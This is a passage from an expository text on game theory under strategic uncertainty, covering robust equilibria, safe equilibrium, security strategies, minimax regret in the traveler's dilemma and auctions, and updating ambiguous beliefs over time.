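where U₁ is the first player's expected payoff, and if the matching condition holds for the second player. When e is 0, the set contains only p₂, and the definition is that of a Nash equilibrium. When e is large enough, the set contains every distribution, and each player uses a security strategy. Klibanoff's equilibrium also requires a player's set of priors to include the truth, but it leaves the size and shape of the set open.

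Lanzetti and colleagues use optimal transport to measure the distance between two probability distributions over actions. For each way of turning one distribution into the other, we multiply each probability moved by how far it moves and add up the results. The distance is the smallest such total. Suppose a rival firm can make 0, 1 or 2 units, and the distance between two outputs is the difference between them. We can turn "0 or 1 with equal probability" into "0 or 2 with equal probability" by moving the half at 1 to 2, for a total of 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. We could also move the half at 0 to 2 and the half at 1 to 0, for a total of 1.5. The distance is the smaller total, 0.5.

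If there are only two actions, a distance of 1 apart, the distance between two strategies is the difference in the probability they give to either action. In the stag hunt, a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag considers any probability of Stag from 1 − e to 1. Stag is worth 4(1 − e) in the worst case, so both hunting stag is an equilibrium as long as e is at most 1/4. In the mixed equilibrium, each hunter chooses Stag with probability 3/4 + e, so the lowest probability the other considers is 3/4. This equilibrium merges with the stag equilibrium at e = 1/4. For larger e, only the hare equilibrium remains.

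A total pessimist with neo-additive beliefs also gives up Stag when his doubt exceeds 1/4, but the two approaches differ when there are more actions, because the robust approach can use distances between actions to treat some deviations as more likely than others. Suppose again that the other hunter could sabotage the hunt, leaving a stag hunter with −10. A pessimist with a doubt of 0.1 values Stag at 2.6, and so does a robust hunter with e = 0.1 if all actions are a distance of 1 apart. If sabotage is instead a distance of 5 from hunting stag, the same e allows it a probability of at most 0.02. The worst case is then that the other hunts hare with probability 0.1, which makes Stag worth 3.6.

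Relative entropy, which Hansen and Sargent use as a penalty, would not work here because it is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability under the center. A hunter who is certain of facing Stag would have no protection against Hare, however large e was.

### Existence and computation

Lanzetti and colleagues prove that a strategically robust equilibrium exists for every e under the same assumptions that guarantee a Nash equilibrium. Finitely many actions for each player are enough, as are closed and bounded action sets with continuous payoffs. As in robust games, a player's worst-case payoff is concave in the player's own strategy. It also varies continuously with the others' strategies, because the set of strategies the player guards against is centered on them and moves smoothly as they change. If payoffs are also concave in the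 player's own action, as in Cournot's model, there is an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, although it still protects against opponents who do.

The worst case over infinitely many distributions looks hard to compute, but it equals the value of a simpler problem. Let d(a, b) be the distance between the opponent's actions a and b. Then the first player's worst-case payoff is the largest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

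Σ p₂(a) · min over b of [U₁(p₁, b) + λ · d(a, b)] − λe.

Suppose an adversary can replace the opponent's intended action a with b, but doing so adds λ to the player's payoff for each unit of distance between a and b. The player chooses λ and gives up λe in return. When both hunters intend to hunt stag, the adversary can leave the player's payoff at 4, or switch the other hunter to Hare, which makes it λ. The player's value is therefore the smaller of 4 and λ, minus λe. This is largest at λ = 4, where it equals 4 − 4e, the same worst case as before.

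This rewriting turns the problem into finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game in which each player also chooses λ. Lanzetti and colleagues use it to show that finding an approximate strategically robust equilibrium lies in PPAD, the complexity class that also contains finding an approximate Nash equilibrium, so robustness makes the problem no harder in this sense. They conjecture that robustness may even make the problem easier, since players can find security strategies quickly by linear programming. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) offers some support for this in games played over time, giving conditions under which sufficiently robust players have a unique equilibrium that standard algorithms find efficiently.

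### A vehicle and a family at a crossing

Lanzetti and colleagues' main example is a game between an autonomous vehicle and a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The payoffs below, with the vehicle's first, come from *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, a talk by co-author Dörfler (2026).

| | Wait | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain speed | 10, −1 | −50, −100 |
| Decelerate | 9, −1 | −5, −10 |
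| Stop | 0, −1 | 0, 10 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In the first, the vehicle maintains its speed and the family waits. In the second, the vehicle stops and the family crosses. In the third, the vehicle decelerates with probability 0.55 and otherwise stops, and the family crosses with probability 9/14.

Suppose any two different actions are a distance of 1 apart and the vehicle's designers expect the family to wait. They guard against the family crossing with any probability up to e, so in the worst case maintaining speed is worth 10 − 60e, decelerating 9 − 14e and stopping 0. Maintaining speed is best only if e is at most 1/46, or about 0.02. Above that, (Decelerate, Wait) replaces (Maintain, Wait) as an equilibrium.

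The other two equilibria depend on the family's willingness to cross. Waiting gives the family a payoff of −1 whatever the vehicle does. If the family expects the vehicle to stop, the worst case is that the vehicle maintains speed with probability e, so crossing yields 10 − 110e. This is at least as good as waiting only while e is at most 0.1. Above 0.1, the family would not cross even if it expected the vehicle to stop, so both equilibria disappear. Only (Decelerate, Wait) remains, and it disappears when e reaches 9/14, or about 0.64, where decelerating becomes worse than stopping. Beyond that, the players use their security strategies, Stop and Wait. Lanzetti and colleagues, who computed the equilibria numerically, report these thresholds as 0.03, 0.11 and 0.65.

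They argue that decelerating is the natural solution and what most human drivers would do. If 3% of families cross, decelerating earns 8.58 on average, against 8.2 for maintaining speed. But neither Nash equilibrium nor security strategies allow this outcome, and trembling-hand perfection does not help because both pure Nash equilibria are strict. However, designers who estimated the share of careless families at anywhere between 3% and 64% would also choose to decelerate, without needing a new equilibrium concept. The new concept contributes more on the family's side, because it explains why a family might wait even when it expects the vehicle to stop.

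### When robustness raises everyone's payoff

Robustness usually lowers a player's payoff if the feared event does not happen. Lanzetti and colleagues found several games in which robustness instead raised both players' actual payoffs, an effect they call coordination via robustification. One is the inspection game from the previous section with both costs known to be 5, where the Nash rates of shirking and inspection are 0.5.

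Now suppose each is robust to deviations by the other. The employee fears more inspections than the equilibrium prescribes, so an inspection rate of 0.5 − e is enough to make working as attractive as shirking. The employer fears more shirking, so a shirking rate of 0.5 − e makes inspecting worthwhile. Both rates fall. For any e between 0 and 0.5, the employee's expected payoff rises from 5 to 5 + 5e − 10e², and the employer's rises from −2.5 to −2.5 + 10e + 10e². Once e passes 0.5, the employee always works but the employer always inspects, which reduces the employer's payoff from nearly 5 to 0.

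In the free-rider game, a public good is worth 1 to each of two players, and one contribution, which costs 0.4, is enough to provide it. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each player contributes with probability 0.6 and has an expected payoff of 0.6. Robust players fear that the other will not contribute, so they contribute with a higher probability, 0.6 + e. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.6 + 0.4e − e², which reaches a maximum of 0.64 at e = 0.2. Comparing robust play only with the mixed equilibrium makes it look slightly better than it is, because the game also has two Nash equilibria in which only one player contributes. In these, the contributor gets 0.6 and the other player gets 1, for a total of 1.6, while the robust players' total is at most 1.28.

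Both examples work because, in a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities must keep the other indifferent. If a player overestimates the chance of a harmful action, the opponent must take it less often to keep that player indifferent. This mechanism requires a mixed equilibrium. In the stag hunt, robustness can do harm, because an e above 1/4 eliminates the stag equilibrium and leaves the hunters with payoffs of 3 instead of 4.

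With continuous actions, the result depends on the type of game, as it does for pessimism. Lanzetti and colleagues show that in a Cournot duopoly, robustness has the same effect as a higher production cost. In the earlier duopoly, where the price is 12 minus total output, each firm now makes (12 − e)/3 units. With e = 1.5, each makes 3.5 instead of 4 and earns 17.5 instead of 16. With e = 3, each makes 3 units and they share the monopoly profit, while their customers pay 6 instead of 4. But if two firms without costs set prices, and each sells 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, both charge 4 and earn 32 in the Nash equilibrium. Firms with e = 3 fear a lower price from the rival, so both charge 3 and earn 27.

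The gains therefore depend on the game, and are likely when caution leads players to do less of something that harms the others. For example, *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) studies electric vehicle owners who choose when to charge and fear unexpected total demand. Robustness lowered costs for all owners in their simulations, and in some settings a well-chosen e brought total costs to the lowest possible level. Lanzetti and colleagues also found that robustness shortened travel times in a version of Braess's paradox, in which a new road link makes the worst equilibrium slower for both drivers.

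### Other ways to allow for mistakes

Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection, from 1975, also considers opponents who stray, but only by arbitrarily small amounts. It keeps the Nash equilibria that are limits of equilibria in which every action has a small positive probability. When a hare is worth 4, the stag equilibrium fails both Selten's test and strategic robustness for every positive e, because any doubt that the opponent will hunt stag makes hare the better choice. When a hare is worth 3, the stag equilibrium passes Selten's test, since it can withstand any tremble of up to 25%. Selten's test does not distinguish this equilibrium from one that can withstand only 2%, so it also accepts the equilibrium in which a vehicle maintains its speed past a waiting family.

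*Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) explains the purpose of such refinements with a poker-like game. In equilibrium, one player either bets the maximum or does not bet, so equilibrium does not fully determine how the other should respond to a smaller bet. A refinement gives a principled way to choose a response when there is no information about the opponent. When there is information, such as records of past play, a player should use it.

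Andersson, Argenton and Weibull developed a similar test for games with a continuum of actions, such as prices. They model a player's uncertainty about an opponent as a probability distribution over the opponent's actions, and call a combination of strategies robust to strategic uncertainty if it is the limit of optimal play as that uncertainty vanishes. When payoffs are continuous, every robust combination is a Nash equilibrium, so the test cannot produce a new outcome such as (Decelerate, Wait).

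Bich's prudent equilibrium (2019) is closer to the work of Lanzetti and colleagues. It is a Nash equilibrium of a game with modified payoffs, and it covers only games with continuous actions. Lanzetti and colleagues derive their payoff modifications, such as the Cournot firm's extra cost, from the distance and e, so they present their work as a principled way to obtain such modifications.

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried 2022) allows for large deviations. With probability ε the opponent tries to minimize the player's payoff, and otherwise plays a best response. The player best responds to this mixture. Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists and that finding one is PPAD-hard. In the stag hunt, a hunter who expects a rational partner to hunt stag values hunting stag at 4(1 − ε), so the threshold is again 1/4.

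The two concepts diverge in Chicken, where two drivers approach a one-lane bridge.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the mixed Nash equilibrium, both drivers swerve with probability 0.9. Suppose the first driver thinks the second is malicious with probability ε = 0.05. A malicious driver always goes straight, but in the safe equilibrium a rational second driver makes up for this by going straight less often. The second driver therefore still goes straight with total probability 0.1, and the first still swerves with probability 0.9. The first driver's strategy changes only when ε exceeds 0.1, and then the first driver always swerves. With strategic robustness, both drivers swerve with probability 0.9 + e, so even a small e makes them more careful.

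Lanzetti and colleagues object that safe equilibrium does not protect against play outside the equilibrium. The example illustrates this, since malice is already part of the equilibrium strategy. They also note that with more than two players, Ganzfried has to choose one as the main player, whom the malicious opponents target. However, ε is easier to interpret than a distance. Ganzfried points out that an "irrational" opponent may only view the payoffs differently or be following a different Nash equilibrium. A player with data on the opponent can replace the malicious strategy with one estimated from that data.

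### Who sets e, and who knows the center?

Lanzetti and colleagues leave the choice of ε to the user. Ganzfried suggests basing it on the stakes and on beliefs about the opponent, with larger values where lives are at risk. Velasevic and colleagues let each player set a separate level for each opponent. For engineers this is an ordinary design decision, and a simulation can show how much is lost with a given value. The value does not always need to be precise, since any ε from about 0.1 to 0.64 makes the vehicle decelerate.

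An economist who wants to predict behaviour has a harder problem. In the stag hunt, the choice between e = 0.2 and e = 0.3 determines whether hunting stag together is possible. The distances between actions are also free parameters, and they can matter as much as e, as in the sabotage example. The theory is easier to test if the same players keep the same e across several games, because an observer can then estimate e in one game and use it in another.

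A deeper objection concerns the center of the set, which is the others' equilibrium strategies. A robust player knows these strategies exactly and doubts only that the others will carry them out. Suppose two hunters both have e = 0.2, but one expects the stag equilibrium and the other the hare equilibrium. The first considers probabilities from 0.8 to 1 that the second will hunt stag, but the second hunts hare, so the first hunts stag alone. Robustness protects him against small departures from the right equilibrium, but it doesn't help if he expects the wrong one. He must also know how cautious his partner is. If the partner's e is 0.3, the partner hunts hare, and the first hunter should not hunt stag even though his own e is only 0.2.

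Velasevic and colleagues argue that opponents are decision-makers with their own objectives, so their behaviour should stay close to what the game prescribes. They show how much even small departures can matter with an example in which two controllers act together to bring a system back to zero. The system's state grows by 5% per period without them and shrinks by about 2% under their Nash strategies, but it grows again if their combined response is slightly too weak. The argument that opponents will stay close to equilibrium is convincing when the game has one equilibrium, as the crossing game does for e between 0.1 and 0.64. The hunters cannot use it to work out which equilibrium to expect when e is below 1/4.

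Feik and colleagues have a better answer for large groups. They concede that a player can't practically know every other player's action, and assume only that each knows the aggregate, such as total electricity demand. Players guard against deviations from this total, which can include the effect of a newcomer joining the game. People could then learn the center from records instead of deducing it from one another's reasoning, though two strangers in a forest have no such records.

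### What full protection costs

A player can avoid the problem of the center by making e so large that the set contains every distribution. The player then needs to know only their own payoffs to find the resulting security strategy, but can lose a lot by using it. In the crossing game, the vehicle earns 0 by stopping instead of 9 by decelerating, and the family still waits. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, examine how general this loss is by comparing players who always use security strategies with players who use Nash strategies in games where interests are not opposed.

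A security strategy guarantees a player a minimum payoff and may earn more than that. No Nash equilibrium gives a player less than this guarantee, but two players who both use security strategies can each earn more than they would in equilibrium.

| | The other chooses X | The other chooses Y | The other chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Y | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Z | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The only pure Nash equilibrium is (Y, Y), which gives each player 5. Z has the highest guaranteed payoff, 4, and two players who choose it get 6 each. The best response to Z is X, which gives 7 to the player who chooses X and 8 to the player who chose Z. A cautious player who chooses Z therefore gets more than the equilibrium payoff even if the opponent anticipates this and responds optimally.

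Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that when both players have at least two actions and one has at least three, there are games in which a pair of security strategies is strictly better for both players than every Nash equilibrium, and this remains true after any small change in the payoffs. The reverse ranking also survives small changes. Across all symmetric games with three actions and ranked payoffs, they find that neither security strategies nor Nash equilibrium is better on balance. With two actions each, security strategies cannot beat every Nash equilibrium for both players. In Chicken, for example, drivers who play their security strategies both swerve and get 0. This is better than the −0.1 each expects in the mixed equilibrium, but in each pure equilibrium one driver gets more than 0.

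The risk of failed coordination is also a reason for caution. In another of their games, which has two Nash equilibria, each player can guarantee 2. If the players choose independently and at random between their two equilibrium strategies, they earn only 1.75 on average. Similarly, if each hunter in the stag hunt is equally likely to follow the stag or the hare equilibrium, they average 2.5 each, less than the 3 that hunting hare guarantees.

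The comparison depends on parts of the payoffs that do not affect a Nash player's choices. Adding an amount to a player's payoffs that depends only on the opponent's action, like Ann's bonus when Bob goes to the beach, leaves the Nash equilibria the same but can change the security strategies. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that for any Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, suitable additions leave its payoffs unchanged and make every pair of security strategies at least as good for both players. Other additions can leave cautious players worse off than in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the village gives each hunter 4 whenever the other hunts hare. Hunting hare together now pays each hunter 7, but Stag guarantees 4 and Hare only 3, so two cautious hunters both hunt stag and get 4 each. With the gift, the stag equilibrium also survives at every e instead of only up to 1/4, although the difference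 in expected payoff between Stag and Hare is unchanged at any given probability that the other hunts stag.

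## Minimizing regret when nothing is assumed about opponents

The village's gift would not change the choice of a hunter who minimizes regret. The regret of an action is the gap between the best payoff the player could have earned, given what the others did, and the payoff the action earned. If a is the player's action and b stands for the others' actions, then

r(a, b) = [highest u(a′, b) over all actions a′] − u(a, b).

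A strategy's regret against opponents' play b is the best payoff available against b minus the payoff the strategy earns. Adding an amount that depends only on b to the player's payoffs raises both terms equally, so regret doesn't change. The minimax regret rule, which Savage and Niehans proposed independently around 1950 for a single decision-maker, is to choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. The player needs no probabilities for b.

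These are the regrets in the original stag hunt.

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Hare | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag with probability 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

A hunter who chooses Stag with probability x has an expected regret of 1 − x if the other hunts stag and 3x if the other hunts hare. The maximum regret is smallest when these are equal, at x = 1/4. A hunter who does not think randomizing protects against regret chooses Hare.

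The mixture guarantees an expected payoff of only 2.25, while the security strategy, Hare, guarantees 3. A hunter who looks only at the guarantee counts this loss but ignores the extra 1 he would have earned by joining a stag hunt. The regret-minimizing and security strategies differ more as each hunter's payoff from a joint stag hunt grows. If that payoff were 100, the security strategy would still be Hare, but a hunter who minimizes regret would hunt stag with probability 0.97.

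Renou and Schlag, in *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty* (2008; journal version 2010), stress that the minimax regret rule does not require anyone to feel regret. It follows from changing the axioms of expected utility. A player who uses it also acts like a Bayesian who holds the belief that makes regret hardest to avoid. In the stag hunt, this belief is a probability of 3/4 that the other player hunts stag, which makes Stag and Hare equally good. A Bayesian with that belief would be indifferent among all mixtures of the two, so the belief is consistent with the hunter's choice but does not predict it.

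### Options nobody would choose

Because regret compares an action with the best alternative, a new option can change how a player ranks the old ones. Suppose a hunter could also rush the stag with a spear, which earns 7 if the other is hunting stag and −10 if not. If the other hunts stag, the regret of Stag is now 3 and that of Hare is 4. If the other hunts hare, their regrets are still 3 and 0. The largest regret is 3 for Stag, 4 for Hare and 13 for the spear, and no mixture has a largest regret as low as 3. A hunter who minimizes his largest regret therefore always hunts stag, although without the spear he would hunt hare with probability 3/4. A player with a single probability, or one who uses maxmin expected utility, might adopt a new option but would never rerank the old ones because of it.

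Renou and Schlag do not find this disturbing, and cite experiments by Simonson and Tversky in which people's choices between two options depended on what else was available. They also point out that an option matters only if it would be best in some case, so a spear that earned less than 4 against a stag hunter would change nothing. The experiments support the rule as a description of people but not as advice, since the hunter has no obvious reason to let an option he rejects decide between the other two. A better defence is that every rule for complete ignorance has a drawback of this kind. Maximin players keep their ranking when the menu changes, but a bonus that depends only on the opponent's action can reverse it. The rules of a game also fix the menu, though a theorist who leaves out a far-fetched action may still get a different answer.

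### Regret near an equilibrium

The rule so far makes no use of what a player knows about the others. In Renou and Schlag's minimax regret equilibrium, players give some credence to equilibrium play. With probability 1 − ε each expects the others to follow their equilibrium strategies, and with probability ε has no idea what they will do. For two players, let R₁ be the first player's expected regret. The strategies s₁ and s₂ are an equilibrium if s₁ minimizes

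(1 − ε) · R₁(s₁, s₂) + ε · [highest R₁(s₁, q) over all strategies q]

and the matching condition holds for the second player. When ε is 0, only the first term remains and the equilibrium is Nash's. When ε is 1, only the second remains, and each player minimizes regret without any reference to the other's strategy.

In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag if ε is at most 1/4, the same threshold as for total pessimists. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt hare if ε is at most 3/4, whereas for total pessimists this is an equilibrium at any ε. Above 3/4, the only equilibrium is for each hunter to hunt stag with probability 1/4, because a hunter with that much doubt also worries about missing a stag.

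The contrast with worst-case reasoning is sharper when two firms without costs compete on price. Suppose a single customer buys from the cheaper firm at any price up to 1. In the Nash equilibrium both firms charge 0. Firms that maximize their worst-case profit still do so when in doubt, because the worst a rival can do is charge 0. A firm that minimizes regret also considers that the rival might charge nearly 1, and a low price would then forgo most of the possible profit. Renou and Schlag show that, for ε up to about 0.39, each firm picks its price at random between ε and 1. A little doubt raises prices a lot, to an average of 0.05 when ε is 0.01 and 0.26 when ε is 0.1.

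With more firms, prices depend on whether each firm thinks its rivals would stray independently or together. Suppose there are five firms and ε = 0.1. If each firm thinks its four rivals stray independently, the chance that all four stray is one in ten thousand, and the average price is below 0.04. If a single cause could make all four stray together, the chance is one in ten and prices are much higher.

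Renou and Schlag prove that an equilibrium exists for every ε, and that every strict Nash equilibrium remains an equilibrium if ε is small enough. For larger ε, players may choose actions that are not rationalizable, since they doubt the others' rationality. Players still have to know which equilibrium to expect, as in strategically robust equilibrium.

### Iterated regret in the traveler's dilemma

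Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, propose a procedure that does not rely on equilibrium. Each player keeps only the actions that minimize maximum regret, assumes the others have done the same, and repeats the calculation with the remaining actions.

The main example is Kaushik Basu's traveler's dilemma. An airline has damaged two travelers' identical luggage and asks each to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, it pays both travelers that amount. Otherwise it pays the lower claim plus $2 to the traveler who made it and the lower claim minus $2 to the other. Both claiming $2 is the only Nash equilibrium, because at any other pair of claims at least one traveler would gain by changing. $2 is also the only rationalizable claim.

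Suppose one traveler claims a and the other claims m. The best reply to m is m − 1, which pays m + 1. If m is below a, the first traveler gets m − 2 and has a regret of 3. If m equals a, the regret is 1. If m is above a, the first traveler gets a + 2, so the regret is m − a − 1, which can be as high as 99 − a. The largest regret is therefore 4 for a claim of 95, 97 for a claim of 2, and only 3 for claims from 96 to 100, which are the only claims left after the first round.

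In the second round, both travelers consider only these five claims. The rows show the first traveler's claim and the columns the other's.

| | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 98 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 99 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Halpern and Pass report that only a claim of 97 survives iterated regret minimization in the Traveler's Dilemma when the reward and penalty are 2 dollars. If they are p dollars instead, for p up to 49, the surviving claim is 101 − 2p, so it is 81 when p is 10. The Nash equilibrium stays at 2 for every p above 1, while the claims people actually make fall as p rises, as the surviving claim does.

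These calculations cover only claims made without randomizing. A traveler who randomizes can reduce the largest regret to slightly below 3, but not below 2.9. Halpern and Pass did not compute the best mixture and doubt that people would find it, but they show that it puts a probability of at most 1/3 on claims of 90 or less.

### What must the travelers believe?

A traveler who is sure that the other will claim 97 should claim 96, which pays 98 instead of 97. The solution therefore cannot rest on common knowledge that both travelers use it. Halpern and Pass instead give each traveler layers of belief. In the first layer, the traveler assumes nothing about the other. In the second, which has a tiny probability, the traveler believes that the other minimizes regret. In the third, which is far less probable still, the traveler believes that the other also expects the traveler to minimize regret,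 and so on. Each layer only breaks ties left by the layers before it. The first layer leaves claims from 96 to 100 tied, and the second breaks the tie in favor of 97. Halpern and Pass prove that exactly one such sequence of beliefs is justifiable in any game, and that it leads to the actions that survive the iteration.

This makes the concept consistent, but reasoning about the opponent then affects the result only when there is a tie. In the traveler's dilemma, a small change in payoffs can break the tie. If the penalty for the higher claimant rose by one cent for each dollar he claimed, only 96 would remain after the first round. This changes the solution by only a dollar, so it hardly matters here.

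In Klibanoff's game, Rowena has a dominated action, D, that would give Colin a payoff of −100 if he chose R. Colin's largest regret is 2 for L and 104 for R, so he deletes R in the first round, before he can take into account that a rational Rowena will not choose D. If she does not choose D, R is better for him than L.

Halpern and Pass give an example that is awkward for their own solution concept, iterated regret minimization. Two players each pick a number from 1 to 20. If both pick k, each gets 2 to the power k. A player who picks k when the other picks k − 1 loses slightly more than half of 2 to the power k, and all other payoffs are 0. The highest remaining number always has slightly larger regret than the rest, so each round deletes it until only 1 is left. The players then get 2 each, although both picking 20 would have given them more than a million each. Halpern and Pass ask whether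 people would really accept this, and suggest that fear of the other choosing 19 might still keep them from choosing 20. That fear could explain why a player avoids 20, but not why anyone would go all the way down to 1.

### Regret about unknown types

Hyafil and Boutilier's *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* applies regret to uncertainty about payoffs instead. Each player takes the others' strategies as given and, for each of his own types, minimizes his largest regret over the types the others might have. Finite games always have a mixed equilibrium of this kind, but may not have a pure one. If each player has only one possible type, the concept reduces to Nash equilibrium, so it adds nothing to Nash equilibrium for two hunters who know each other's payoffs.

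Suppose either hunter may be hungry and nobody knows the odds. A hungry hunter hunts hare. If ordinary hunters always hunted stag, an ordinary hunter's regret from Hare would be 1 against an ordinary partner, and his regret from Stag would be 3 against a hungry one. To minimize his largest regret, he would hunt stag only a quarter of the time. Against partners who do that, Hare is better whatever their type, so in the only equilibrium everyone hunts hare. With a common prior, the stag equilibrium can survive a small chance of a hungry partner, but here the possibility alone eliminates it.

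Hyafil and Boutilier also let the designer of the rules minimize regret. In one example, an arbitrator can give a painting to a divorcing husband or wife, give it to a museum, or burn it. Each spouse may be strongly or weakly attached to the painting. If only one claims a strong attachment, that spouse gets it with probability 0.73, the other gets it with probability 0.23, and the arbitrator burns it otherwise. The risk of burning exactly offsets what a weakly attached spouse would gain by claiming a strong attachment.

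*Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty* (Konczer, 2025) studies games with unknown facts about which no player has private information. Each player maximizes expected utility under the prior that maximizes that player's own expected regret. In one example, an attacker and a defender each choose between a hill route and a valley route, and a storm would destroy an army attacking through the hills. In equilibrium, the defender acts as if the chance of calm weather were 0.71 and the attacker as if it were 0.41. Their priors differ even though they have the same information, because they would regret different mistakes.

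### Bidding without knowing how rivals bid

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Maximizing the guaranteed payoff doesn't help a bidder choose among bids up to their value, because any of them may lose and earn nothing. Kasberger and Schlag (2022), in *Robust Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, instead minimize the largest possible regret, the profit a bidder misses by not making the best bid in hindsight. Suppose a bidder with value v bids b. If all rivals bid 0, the bidder wins but could have paid almost nothing, so the regret is about b. If the highest rival bids just above b, the bidder misses a profit of about v − b. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at b = v/2.

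A bidder who is sure that the highest rival bid will be at least L should bid (v + L)/2. With a value of 100 and a floor of 40, the bid is 70 and the loss is at most 30. That guarantee is weak because it covers implausible cases, such as every rival bidding exactly 40. Kasberger and Schlag therefore advise bidders to check whether the worst case could happen and rule it out if it could not. Suppose the highest rival bid lies between L and v, and its probability of falling in any interval in that range is between one third and three times the probability under a uniform distribution. The same bid then loses less than 15% of v − L, or less than 9 in the example.

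Kasberger and Schlag measure a bidder's loss against the distribution of rivals' bids rather than the realized bids. A bidder who knew the distribution could then reduce the loss to 0, whereas even the best bid often looks too high once the rivals' bids are known. Gretschko and Mass (2024), in *Worst-Case Equilibria in First-Price Auctions*, keep equilibrium but assume that bidders know only the average of their rivals' values. They find an essentially unique worst-case equilibrium, which is efficient.

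The simple rule does not depend on the number of rivals. With five bidders whose values are uniformly distributed from 0, the Bayesian Nash bid is 80% of the bidder's value, so bidding half would usually lose. Another of Kasberger and Schlag's rules gives a bid that rises with the number of bidders. It assumes that each rival has at least a 15% chance of bidding independently and at random between L and v, and may otherwise do anything. Kasberger and Schlag tested this rule on data from a laboratory experiment and from timber auctions, measuring each bidder's average loss as a share of the highest payoff available against the rivals' actual bids.

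| | Laboratory | Timber auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Robust bid | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Bayesian Nash bid | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Bids people actually made | 10.5% | 6.6% |

The robust bid does about as well as the equilibrium bid with much less information. The timber figures rely on estimates of the bidders' values from other auctions, and both tests hold rivals' bids fixed, though those bids would change if many bidders adopted the rule. Kasberger and Schlag acknowledge that a bidder would then have to think about rivals' values and sophistication, which could lead back to equilibrium analysis.

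## Ambiguity over time: updating, backward induction and learning

In most of the games so far, players choose once, simultaneously. When they move in turn or meet repeatedly, they learn about one another, and a player with a set of priors or a capacity has to revise it. A player with a single prior can update by Bayes' rule without conflict between earlier plans and later choices. Ellsberg's three-color urn, with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones in unknown proportion, shows the conflict that arises without a single prior.

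### News about the urn

Suppose a bettor thinks the probability of black is between 1/6 and 1/2 and uses the maxmin rule. A bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3 and a bet on red or yellow is worth 1/2, so the bettor chooses black or yellow. The experimenter then draws a ball, announces that it is not yellow, and offers to exchange the bet for the other one, so the choice is now between black and red.

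The most natural way to revise a set of priors is to apply Bayes' rule to each of them, a method called prior-by-prior updating. If black had prior probability b, red now has posterior probability (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which is 2/3 when b is 1/6 and 0.4 when b is 1/2. The lowest probability of winning is 0.4 for a bet on red and 1/3 for a bet on black, so the bettor accepts the exchange.

Both bets win if the ball is yellow, so a bettor who exchanges whenever it is not yellow ends up with the payoffs of the bet on red or yellow, which they rejected at the start. A bettor who foresees this should be willing to give up as much as 1/6 in utility to prevent the announcement. A person with a single prior, deciding alone, never gives up utility to avoid free information.

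*Extensive Form Games with Uncertainty Averse Players* (Lo 1995) uses a different rule, which keeps only the priors that made the news most likely. Here that leaves b = 1/2, so black now has probability 0.6 and the bettor keeps the bet on black or yellow. But with Ellsberg's other pair of bets, the rule reverses the bettor's choice. Before the draw the bettor would take red over black, since red is worth 1/3 and black 1/6, but after the news would want to exchange red for black.

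No other updating rule can satisfy both bettors, because the announcement turns both of the original choices into the same choice between red and black. Three requirements therefore conflict in this example. The first is that people may be averse to ambiguity, as in Ellsberg's usual choices. The second, dynamic consistency, is that they carry out their plans. The third, consequentialism, is that they ignore what their bets would have paid in events that did not happen. Consequentialism implies that the bettor makes the same choice after the news whichever pair of bets came first, but dynamic consistency implies that the choice is red in one case and black in the other. Lo cites a more general result, proved by Epstein and Le Breton, that no way of updating a set of priors is dynamically consistent for every choice and every piece of news.

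### Which requirement to give up

Eran Hanany, Peter Klibanoff and Sujoy Mukerji give up consequentialism in their work on games. Their players have smooth ambiguity preferences and revise their beliefs so that a plan that was best at the start remains best later. Such a bettor keeps the bet on black or yellow, and would also have kept a bet on red. The drawback is that two people with the same information and the same remaining payoffs may choose differently because of what a yellow ball would have paid. The same is true of Liu's players, who adjust their attitudes to risk according to their original plans.

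Other economists let plans change but assume that people foresee the changes. Under consistent planning, people predict their later choices and pick the best plan among those they will carry out. The bettor then knows that both bets lead to the same payoffs, worth 1/2, and is indifferent between them. This approach is realistic about human weakness, but such a person knowingly does worse than someone who can make a binding commitment.

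A third approach, which Marieke Pahlke has applied to games with private information, allows only sets of priors that create no conflict. In the urn example, the set would be enlarged to include every combination of a probability of yellow between 1/6 and 1/2 and a probability of red, given that the ball is not yellow, between 0.4 and 2/3. The bet on red or yellow is then worth 0.5 and the bet on black or yellow only 0.44, so the bettor chooses red or yellow and still prefers red after the announcement. But some distributions in the set give red a probability of 0.2 and others 0.56, although the bettor knows that it is 1/3. The bettor also no longer makes the usual choice in Ellsberg's example, which is black or yellow.

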